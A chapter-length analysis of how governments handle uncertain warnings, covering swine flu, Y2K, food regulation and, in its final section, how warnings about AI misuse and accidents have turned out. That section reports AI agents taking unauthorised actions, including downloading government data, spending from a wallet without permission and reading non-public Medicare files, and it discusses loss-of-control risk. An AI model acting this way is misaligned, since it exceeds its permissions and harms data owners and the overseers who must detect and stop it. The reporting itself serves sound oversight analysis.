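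Information can also get lost inside a monitoring system. An American satellite had already recorded very low ozone over Antarctica when the British paper appeared, but the software had flagged the readings as probable errors and scientists had not finished checking them. A scan for new harms needs someone assigned to check readings that seem implausible.

Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then director of the European Environment Agency, similarly judged in the preface to the 2001 volume that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. The preface measures neither factor, but his judgement fits leaded petrol and asbestos well. It fits BSE less well, because ministers acted on most of the advice they received and that advice was too reassuring.

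### What these cases cannot show

This section includes only warnings that proved right, so they can show how governments mishandle true warnings but not how often warnings are true. Using them to estimate that rate would be selection bias, the error of drawing conclusions from examples chosen by their outcome.

Suppose experts issue 1,000 similar warnings, of which 50 come true, and ten other disasters happen without warning. A historian who studies the 60 disasters will find that experts warned of 83% of them, and may conclude that officials should listen more. But an official deciding whether to act on one of the 1,000 warnings needs to know how often such warnings come true, which is 5% of the time.

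A 5% chance may still justify action. In the leaded petrol example, it would have barely justified the one-year halt and been far too low to justify the permanent ban. Officials therefore need a rough idea of how often similar warnings come true before they choose a measure, and they cannot get this from a collection of disasters.

The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of its cases are false negatives, so it included a review of 88 alleged false alarms in its second volume. The agency's editors and advisers chose the topics, and it invited authors who had already studied them extensively. Such authors know the evidence well, but they are unlikely to choose a forgotten warning that proved wrong.

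Hindsight bias makes the problem worse. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was more predictable than people who don't know do. When specialists search for the first warning after a disaster, they can usually find one, because somebody has warned about most things. That warning then stands out from the many others the same office received.

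At the time of the 1925 conference, a careful official had reasons to question both Henderson's calculation and the Navy officer's flight, although a modern reader naturally gives more weight to the calculation. Henderson had assumed that all the lead left the exhaust pipe, and the officer was one healthy adult exposed for one day. The official could reasonably have concluded that nobody knew, which was a good argument for a proper study but a weaker one for a permanent ban.

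The same caution applies to the European Environment Agency's claim that its historical health cases offered "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action". That may be true of leaded petrol by the 1960s, when independent researchers were challenging the industry's data. It is much less obviously true of 1922, when the warning was mainly one chemist's reasoning about dust.

Some of the agency's 12 lessons, such as monitoring for the long term and keeping regulators independent of the companies they regulate, are sound even if most warnings are false. Monitoring, for example, costs little when there is nothing to find. The last lesson, to act when there are "reasonable grounds for concern", is harder to apply because the cases do not show how often such concerns turn out to be mistaken.

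## Testing the methods on alarms that proved wrong

Officials also need to know how often governments have acted on warnings that proved false, and what the mistakes cost. When the European Environment Agency prepared its 2001 volume, it asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, reports a more thorough search.

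### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases of health or environmental regulation that someone had called needless, most of them from a few publications.

A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk.

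| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu vaccination |

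The other three false positives were warning labels on saccharin, American limits on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a blight that returned but did far less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced" and should not stop governments from taking justified precautions.

They do show that many complaints about needless regulation are wrong. Critics even cited the destruction of the ozone layer as a baseless scare. Officials should check such claims before drawing lessons from them.

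### Why four out of 88 is not an error rate

The 88 cases come from critics' complaints rather than a sample of regulations, so the review would miss needless measures that no critic wrote about, however many there were. To estimate how often precaution goes wrong, researchers would need to list all the precautions regulators took in some period and check each one. Hansen and Tickner write that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but they did not count either across all warnings.

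The result depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. The other 32 are either real risks or false positives. False positives would make up 6% of all 64 cases if every unsettled risk proved real, and 56% if every one proved imaginary and regulators had acted on all of them. Some will certainly move towards "real", since the list counts mad cow disease as unsettled although people have died from its human form.

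Harmless products may stay in the unsettled group for decades, because it is hard to show that they do no harm. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A ban can make this harder by removing the users whose good health would have been evidence of safety.

The definition also leaves out some regulatory mistakes. In the 2007 version of the review, Hansen and colleagues meant to include over-regulation of minor risks, but the test is only whether the suspected risk existed. A rule that cost €1bn and prevented one death would not count as a mistake, because the risk was real. A ban that did more harm than good by creating a different danger might not count either, because the review puts such trade-offs in a separate category.

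Alarms can do harm even when they lead to no regulation. After a 1998 study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, vaccination rates fell in Britain, even though health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. A count of bad regulations can reasonably exclude this case, but a ministry deciding whether to publicise a weak warning should include such effects among the possible harms.

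Even an accurate count would not show that governments could safely act on weaker evidence. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false positives may be rare partly because regulators demand so much proof and expect industry to challenge them. In the earlier example of a ministry with 100 warnings, a high bar for action led to four needless measures and a low bar led to 32. Someone who had seen only the first figure would badly underestimate how many needless measures a lower bar would produce.

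### The swine flu decision of 1976

In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with influenza. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the sick had the usual strain, but in February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in four recruits, including the one who died. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, published by the National Academy of Sciences, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg used interviews to reconstruct what followed.

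Tests at Fort Dix eventually pointed to 13 illnesses and up to 500 infections, so the virus was passing between people. Experts linked a similar virus to the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. People under 50 probably had no immunity. The new strains of 1957 and 1968 had both caused pandemics, and a popular theory, based on very few past pandemics, held that one occurred roughly every 11 years. But by March, investigators had found no spread between people outside the base.

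For once, there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. But David Sencer, the CDC's director, and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme, later wrote that they felt rushed because manufacturers had just finished that year's supply and usually slaughtered their roosters at that point. Vaccine was grown in fertilised hens' eggs, so without the roosters, production could not restart for several months (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*).

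The CDC's advisory committee met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none gave a figure aloud. One member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had rejected stockpiling the day before, because a vaccine takes two weeks to give immunity and air travellers could spread flu across the country faster than that. A colleague also warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

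Three days later Sencer finished a memo with four options.

| Option | Who buys the vaccine | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing new | Whoever wants it | The usual providers |
| Minimum response | The government for groups it already covers, other people for themselves | The usual providers |
| Government programme | The federal government, for everyone | Public health services |
| Combined programme | The federal government, for everyone | Public services and private doctors |

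Sencer recommended the combined programme, which would cost an estimated $134m, including $100m for vaccine. None of the options was to make the vaccine and wait before using it.

The danger seemed more certain as the proposal moved up through the government. David Mathews, the health secretary, asked how likely a pandemic was and heard that the probability was unknown. That day he wrote to the budget director that there was evidence of a coming epidemic and that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans. On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked a group of scientists, which did not include Alexander, for objections. None of them objected, though one later regretted staying silent. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135m to vaccinate everyone in the country.

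Early in the programme, children did not respond to a single dose, and manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government accepted liability for side effects. Vaccination began in the autumn and reached 40 to 45 million people in ten weeks, about a fifth of the population. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, among the vaccinated. Swine flu had not returned by mid-December, when the CDC had reports of 107 of these cases, six of them fatal, and officials suspended the programme.

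Hansen and Tickner report that the disease affected one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At that rate, 40 million vaccinated people would have had 200 to 400 cases, so the December count was probably incomplete. The federal government spent over $100m on the programme and the states about $24m. More than 4,100 lawsuits cost roughly another $100m. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination.

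### What a staged plan would have changed

In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg point out that Sencer had combined two decisions with different deadlines. Officials had to order the vaccine within about two weeks, but they could have waited months to decide whether to use it. They could also have decided in advance what would trigger its use, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

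| When | Decision | What officials could learn first |
|---|---|---|
| March | Order the vaccine | Whether a pandemic is possible |
| Summer | Send supplies to the states and settle liability | The right dose for children, and what insurers will cover |
| Autumn | Vaccinate if there has been a second outbreak, otherwise keep the vaccine in storage | Whether the virus has appeared anywhere else |

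Such a plan might have failed in a real pandemic. Some sceptical state officials claimed they could have vaccinated their residents within two months of a new outbreak. Vaccinating 200 million people at the actual programme's pace would have taken about 44 weeks. People would have come forward faster if their neighbours were falling ill, but the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each peaked less than six months after scientists discovered the virus.

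In *WHO Knows Best?*, the historian George Dehner (2010) makes a similar objection to the World Health Organization's advice in April 1976. The WHO's experts listed stockpiling vaccine as the first option for countries that could make it. Dehner argues that they settled on watchful waiting largely because few countries could produce enough vaccine for everyone. The advice proved right, but Dehner thinks it relied on disease monitoring too patchy to give timely warning.

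Whether waiting would have saved lives depended on the probability of a pandemic, as a rough calculation shows. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. Suppose that swine flu would have killed as many, and that vaccinating a fifth of the population in advance would have prevented a fifth of the deaths, or 6,600. Suppose also that waiting for a second outbreak would have halved this benefit. Waiting would then have led to 3,300 more deaths if a pandemic came. If the vaccine killed six people, waiting would have saved lives on average only if the probability of a pandemic was below about 0.2%. If it killed 30, the threshold would have been about 0.9%.

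These figures favour vaccinating in advance if the probability of a pandemic is 2% to 20%. But the vaccine was not ready until the autumn, and by then officials had gone more than six months without finding another outbreak. If the probability had fallen to 0.1%, waiting had become the safer choice. A staged plan would have required officials to estimate the probability again before the first injection. It would have saved little of the original budget, most of which went on making the vaccine, but it could have avoided the injuries and most of the lawsuits.

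Officials reviewed the programme in June and July. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, this changed nothing because health officials still described a pandemic as possible, with an unknown probability, so Ford had no grounds to reconsider. An adviser who had put the probability at 10% in March would have had to say in July whether that figure was still right.

### What the other methods would have advised on swine flu

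Horizon scanning had already worked, since laboratories identified the new strain within weeks. The difficulty was interpreting a signal that matched what many experts expected. Careful analysts would also have asked how often new flu strains infect a few people and then disappear. Nobody knew, because earlier small outbreaks could easily have gone unnoticed.

Expert elicitation would have revealed the private odds and separated the chance of a pandemic from its severity. Suppose the virus had a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spread, a 2% chance of being as deadly as in 1918. The chance of a pandemic that deadly would then have been 0.2%. In his note, Mathews treated it as close to certain.

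An expected-value analysis appeared only in September. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet estimated that an epidemic could cost over $6bn. Using a 10% chance of an epidemic, they found that offering the vaccine to the whole population was not the best option. A programme for adults aged 25 and over was worthwhile if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine.

The low turnout therefore mattered a great deal. If vaccinating a fifth of the population prevented a fifth of the $6bn loss, the $135m budget would pay for itself only when the probability of an epidemic was above 11%. This threshold also depends on the value placed on a life. At the $10m that American agencies use today, preventing 6,600 deaths is worth $66bn. The budget is less than $1bn in today's money, so the threshold falls below 2%. The programme could therefore have passed a cost-benefit test in March and still have been worse than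 a staged plan.

The precautionary principle gave no clear answer, because both sides were being cautious. Ford wanted to "gamble on the side of caution" by vaccinating everyone, while Alexander was wary of putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. A strong version of the principle would have forbidden both vaccinating and not vaccinating. The European Commission's milder version, which calls for regular reviews, is consistent with making the vaccine and then reconsidering.

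Analysts using robust decision-making would have looked for futures in which each plan failed. Vaccinating everyone does badly if no pandemic comes and the vaccine has a rare side effect, while stockpiling does badly if the virus spreads faster than the states can distribute the vaccine. The analysts could then have tried to improve the stockpile plan, for example by storing doses in every state and training people to give them.

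### Saccharin and food irradiation

In 1977 the United States required warning labels on products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now accept that it does not cause bladder cancer in people, and the government has dropped the labels. Officials could not have known this in 1977. Their mistake did limited damage because the labels left people free to keep using saccharin and encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. Expected-value reasoning would have required much weaker evidence for a label than for a ban.

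Irradiating food kills bacteria and insects. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found that food irradiated at low and moderate doses was safe to eat, and the United States began approving more uses in 1983. Hansen and Tickner think the delay had little effect on consumers because better hygiene could achieve the same result. That is true only where producers improved their hygiene. By one estimate, irradiating a tenth of American poultry would have saved up to $50m a year, though many shoppers would not buy irradiated food even when it was legal.

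The 1968 decision was reasonable, but regulators needed a date for reviewing it and someone responsible for the missing research. Without these, a harmless product can stay restricted because nobody has to reopen the question.

### The Year 2000 problem

In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explains that programmers in the 1950s and 1960s stored years as two digits because computer memory was so expensive. They expected companies to replace the machines long before 2000. But many programs remained in use, and some would treat the year 2000 as 1900. A payroll program might calculate that someone hired in 1990 had worked for minus 90 years.

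Nobody knew how serious the failures would be. In June 1998 the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, could not say whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a worldwide recession (FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*). American governments and businesses spent about $100bn on preparations, and one journalist put the worldwide cost at $500bn.

The date passed with hundreds of reported faults but no serious disruption. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies charged customers twice, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), concluded that the spending had been necessary.

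One part of the alarm was exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors built into equipment such as medical devices, to fail. Tests in late 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, or about ten failures per million chips instead of 20,000 to 30,000.

### Telling prevention from a false alarm

When a government acts on a warning and nothing happens, either the action worked or there was never much danger. A country that had repaired its computers for Y2K would have seen few computer failures on New Year's Day 2000 in either case, so their absence is almost no help in choosing between the two explanations.

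Countries that did little are more informative. The United States spent more per person than Italy, Spain or Russia, yet those countries also avoided major failures. This is real evidence that the danger was smaller than many people feared, but it is weaker than it looks. The Senate committee gave several reasons why poorly prepared countries might have done better than expected:

- They may have depended less on computers than outsiders assumed.
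- Many made repairs in the last two months of 1999, using tools and experience from countries that had started earlier.
- Multinational companies had repaired their own systems there and pushed their hosts to prepare.
- Some organisations switched to manual operation or kept extra staff ready. Others set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem.

Some failures also went unreported. Official reports from 32 countries listed no incidents, although reliable news services had described many there. Bennett said people abroad had been too embarrassed to discuss their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

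Suppose an official initially put the chance of a serious danger at 50%. The next table uses invented probabilities to show how a quiet outcome should change that estimate. If there was no serious danger, a quiet outcome was certain.

| What the country did | Chance of a quiet outcome if the danger was serious | Belief afterwards that the danger was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired nearly everything | 95% | 49% |
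| Did almost nothing | 20% | 17% |
| Started late, but borrowed repairs and used manual backups | 70% | 41% |

Before treating a country as evidence of a false alarm, a researcher has to find out what it did about the threat. Comparing similar systems, such as repaired and unrepaired payroll programs in the same country, would be better than comparing countries' total spending, because countries with more computers had both more to repair and more to lose.

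The same test is much clearer for swine flu. The virus did not reappear anywhere in the winter of 1976–77, even in countries without mass vaccination, so the American programme cannot have prevented a pandemic in those countries.

Unlike most feared disasters, the Year 2000 problem could also be tested in advance. Engineers could copy a program, set the clock forward and see what broke. To justify the spending later, officials could have kept the results of such tests on unrepaired programs and a written forecast of what would fail without repairs. A critic could then have checked the forecast against what happened where people missed a fault.

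### What the methods would have advised before 2000

Anyone using expected value should have asked which repairs were worth making, not only whether to act. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious failures would cost the United States $500bn. Repairing the most important systems would cost $40bn and prevent 80% of the loss, while repairing the rest would cost $60bn and prevent the other 20%. The $40bn is worth spending if the probability of serious failures is above 10%, but the $60bn is worth spending only if it is above 60%. The Senate committee, which had spent nearly two years urging people to prepare, judged that the dangers were too great to justify a smaller effort, but its report did not compare the $100bn with a cheaper programme.

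Some of the money would have been well spent even without the date problem, because organisations replaced old equipment and made their first proper lists of the systems they depended on. Any calculation should subtract such benefits from the cost.

A precautionary rule could reasonably have put the burden of proof on operators of power stations and payment systems, because they could test their own equipment. Applying the same rule to every office computer would have been out of proportion to the harm.

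Waiting for a trigger such as a first wave of failures made little sense, because most repairs had to be finished by a fixed date. Officials could still have worked in stages, testing a sample of each kind of equipment before paying to replace all of it. Earlier tests of embedded chips might have saved a lot of money.

Robust decision-making would have favoured backup plans, such as manual controls and extra staff on the night, because they help whichever systems fail. The experience of countries that started late suggests that such plans were useful, but they were a poor substitute for repairing systems that nobody could run by hand, such as a large bank's accounts.

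## How past warnings about AI have turned out

The swine flu and Year 2000 alarms ended at a known time, so historians can say how they turned out. Most warnings about AI have no such end date. They can also be right about what will happen but wrong about when, or about how much damage it will do. Four labels are therefore more useful than "right" and "wrong":

- **Confirmed in kind:** the predicted type of event has happened.
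- **Confirmed in scale:** it has also been about as large as predicted.
- **Delayed:** it has happened, but later than expected.
- **Unsupported so far:** it has not happened, or nobody has found good evidence that it has.

| Warning | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and propagandists will misuse text generators | February 2019 | Delayed, then confirmed in kind; mass persuasion unsupported so far |
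| A deepfake could decide an election | 2018 | Deceptive fakes confirmed in kind; a changed result unsupported so far |
| AI will make cyberattacks cheaper and more common | February 2018 | Delayed, then confirmed in kind; large-scale discovery of flaws confirmed, comparable damage not |
| AI will help many more people carry out biological attacks | July 2023 | Unsupported so far |
| AI systems will do harm that their designers did not intend | June 2016 | Confirmed in kind, with small consequences |

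These are five prominent warnings, not a random sample, so they give no hit rate for AI warnings in general.

### Misuse of text generators

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. It included no prediction of when these would happen or how common they would be, so nobody can judge the warning's accuracy on scale.

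OpenAI then released progressively larger versions in February, May, August and November. In August, it said that malicious use of the third version could change its plan to release the fourth. This was an early and loosely defined trigger for revising a release plan.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). They found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but nobody directly misusing it. Most of them understood little about the technology, and the researchers thought press coverage of OpenAI's own announcement had prompted the discussion. The researchers acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals would be much harder to observe.

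Withholding the model only partly explains this result. A group of students published a similar model during the nine months of staged release, and anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 since November 2019. A better explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to save a spammer much work. Even on familiar topics, only about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable, so someone had to check the output.

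Critics disagreed about how OpenAI had handled the warning. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving evidence for them. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "all the fanfare". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research. OpenAI gave up little by delaying the full release and could end the delay at any time, so weak evidence was enough to justify the precaution.

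In November 2019, OpenAI predicted more precisely that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable. That has proved correct. In April 2026, the FBI published its first count of losses to AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893m.

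| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216m | $10m | 4.8% |
| All complaints | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

The true AI-related share is probably higher, since the FBI believes many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved. But some of these scams would have worked without AI, so the total doesn't measure how much AI added to losses. It also includes losses from scams that used cloned voices and fake videos, which GPT-2 could not produce.

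Political misuse has also happened, but with little visible effect. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts for fake personas. Some posed as Americans worried about data centres and electricity bills. Most posts received little or no observable engagement. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the popularity of the accounts that posted the material seemed to matter more than the use of AI.

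OpenAI closed the accounts, but this does not explain why so few people engaged with posts that had already appeared. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI can monitor only its own users, and it notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models running on local computers.

### Deepfakes and elections

A deepfake is a realistic AI-generated recording or image of a real person. In *Deep Fakes* (2018), the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that a fake could sway an election if it came out too late for the victim to rebut it.

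The first large test of warnings about AI in elections was 2024, when many of the world's most populous countries voted. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden still won. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases they examined from that year's elections. They argued that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute counted 27 viral AI-generated items in the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result.

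American regulators quickly declared AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal and fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6m. These actions may have deterred imitators, but they cannot explain why the fakes that did circulate had no measurable effect on election results.

Campaigns spent $187m promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Some were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas, but many were not, and some campaigns only used AI in place of stock footage. Labelling is unlikely to have made the advertisements harmless, because most AI videos weren't labelled. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose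 it, Fortune reported.

About 90% of the AI-generated advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who lost both houses of Congress by wide margins. Deepfakes are therefore unlikely to have decided control of Congress, though the advertisements might have reduced the Republicans' losses.

In a race where two percentage points separate the candidates, a deepfake could produce a tie by making one voter in 100 switch from the leader to the runner-up. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it could easily miss such an effect. The lack of evidence that a deepfake has changed a result is therefore reassuring only about large effects.

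### AI-enabled cyberattacks

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which looked about five years ahead. They expected AI to make cyberattacks cheaper and therefore more common, partly by helping attackers find flaws in software.

In late 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) still described cyber activity that followed conventional patterns. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues pointed to growing evidence of AI use in real attacks.

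The number of known software flaws then rose sharply. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share applies to both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026 and fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. This supports the prediction that attacks would become more common, but a count of exploited flaws does not show how many organisations were harmed or how much they lost.

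Finding flaws also helps defenders, if they can fix them before attackers exploit them. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year. Smaller projects may not keep up. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that a public ledger of flaws found by Anthropic's AI listed roughly 5,100, of which only 217 were marked as fixed.

The most alarming case involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using AI. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would strike before sites were repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports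 of mass exploitation.

As with the Year 2000 problem, the quiet outcome alone does not show whether the precautions worked, and five days is a short time. Researchers could learn more by following ordinary websites that were slow to install the fix. If attackers broke into most of them, the repairs probably prevented a great deal of damage elsewhere, but if they left most alone, the warnings overstated how quickly criminals can use such a flaw.

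Emergency repairs can also cause harm. The US director of national intelligence said that work to fix flaws had caused an outage at the National Security Agency in November, the Associated Press reported.

### Help with biological weapons

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would fill in the missing steps of making a biological weapon. He said this could enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. Unlike most of these warnings, this one had a deadline, which passed in July 2026.

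No biological attack has caused mass casualties since the prediction, but the prediction was about what people would be able to do, so trials with beginners are a better test. Developers added biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, so the safeguards do not show that AI helps beginners carry out such an attack.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the AI group (four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (five people). With so few completions, the trial could have missed a substantial difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough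 to rule out chance.

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer as beginners without them. The two results are compatible, because a person can know the right answer and still fail at the laboratory bench. Both studies used models that are now out of date, and better models might give more practical help.

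The safeguards may have stopped some people from getting dangerous help. They are unlikely to explain the second study's results, since about 90% of its participants reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite them. They also do not explain the lack of attacks very well, because such attacks were already rare. If a serious attack would normally happen once in 100 years and AI has doubled the rate, the chance of three years without one would fall only from 97% to 94%. Officials will learn much more from new trials than from waiting to see whether anyone attacks.

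### Agents acting outside their instructions

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that AI systems could cause accidents, which they defined as unintended harm. A system might damage something in its surroundings while pursuing an ordinary goal. The paper gave no date for when such accidents would occur, and few systems at the time could act on their own outside a laboratory or a game.

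By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most occurred in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. The next table gives the consequences of four incidents that became public.

| What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| An agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission | OpenAI disclosed it in October |
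| An agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use | OpenAI discovered it in September, about three months later |
| Agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki | Outside researchers reported it in September |
| An agent read non-public files in an Australian Medicare data portal | OpenAI told the Australian government in September, nearly three months later |

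OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki incident and promised rules for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents and announced a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

The Medicare breach is the best documented case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the portal, read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything.

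OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but did not email the agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 |
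| From that record to the email | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the second stage by about 26 days. It would not have shortened the first, which depended on how well OpenAI monitored its agents. The government could have shortened the third stage itself, for example by giving AI companies an emergency contact.

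Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the Medicare breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised it in a speech at the United Nations, and three other government systems may have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The breach also gave it a new argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

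OpenAI says it has strengthened its security, blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. These safeguards came after most of the incidents, so they cannot explain why the consequences were small. That was probably due in part to luck in what the agents reached.

### What small incidents show about large ones

People worried about loss of control predicted that AI agents would do things like breach a data portal. Whether such a breach should raise our estimate of the probability of a catastrophe depends on how surprising it would have been if the sceptics were right.

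Suppose the ministry with €0.5bn had given 5% weight to the experts who put *p* at 10% and 95% weight to those who put it at 0.1%. Its average *p* was then about 0.6%, so it funded the fraud programme. The next table shows how the incidents of 2026 should change that average.

| How likely the incidents were if *p* is 10%, compared with 0.1% | New weight on 10% | New average *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 5% | 0.6% |
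| 1.5 times as likely | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| 3 times as likely | 13.6% | 1.5% |

The catastrophe programme ranks above the fraud programme once the average passes 1%, which requires the incidents to have been about 1.9 times as likely on the worried experts' view. A sceptic who always expected agents to misbehave in minor ways has little reason to change position, but one who thought such behaviour appeared only in contrived experiments should change a good deal.

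There are good reasons to raise the estimate. Earlier evidence that AI systems tend to undermine human control came largely from experiments in which researchers pushed models to do so. But in the Medicare case, the agent had an ordinary research task and affected a real government. The delay in finding the incidents also matters, because a company cannot stop an agent if it does not know what the agent is doing.

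Workplace safety offers a precedent for treating small accidents as warnings. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every serious injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would also prevent large ones.

The rate of minor accidents is known to be a sometimes misleading guide to the risk of a major one. An explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. Managers had been reassured by a low rate of personal injuries, but slips and falls have different causes from explosions. By the same reasoning, a high rate of minor AI incidents does not necessarily mean that a catastrophe is close.

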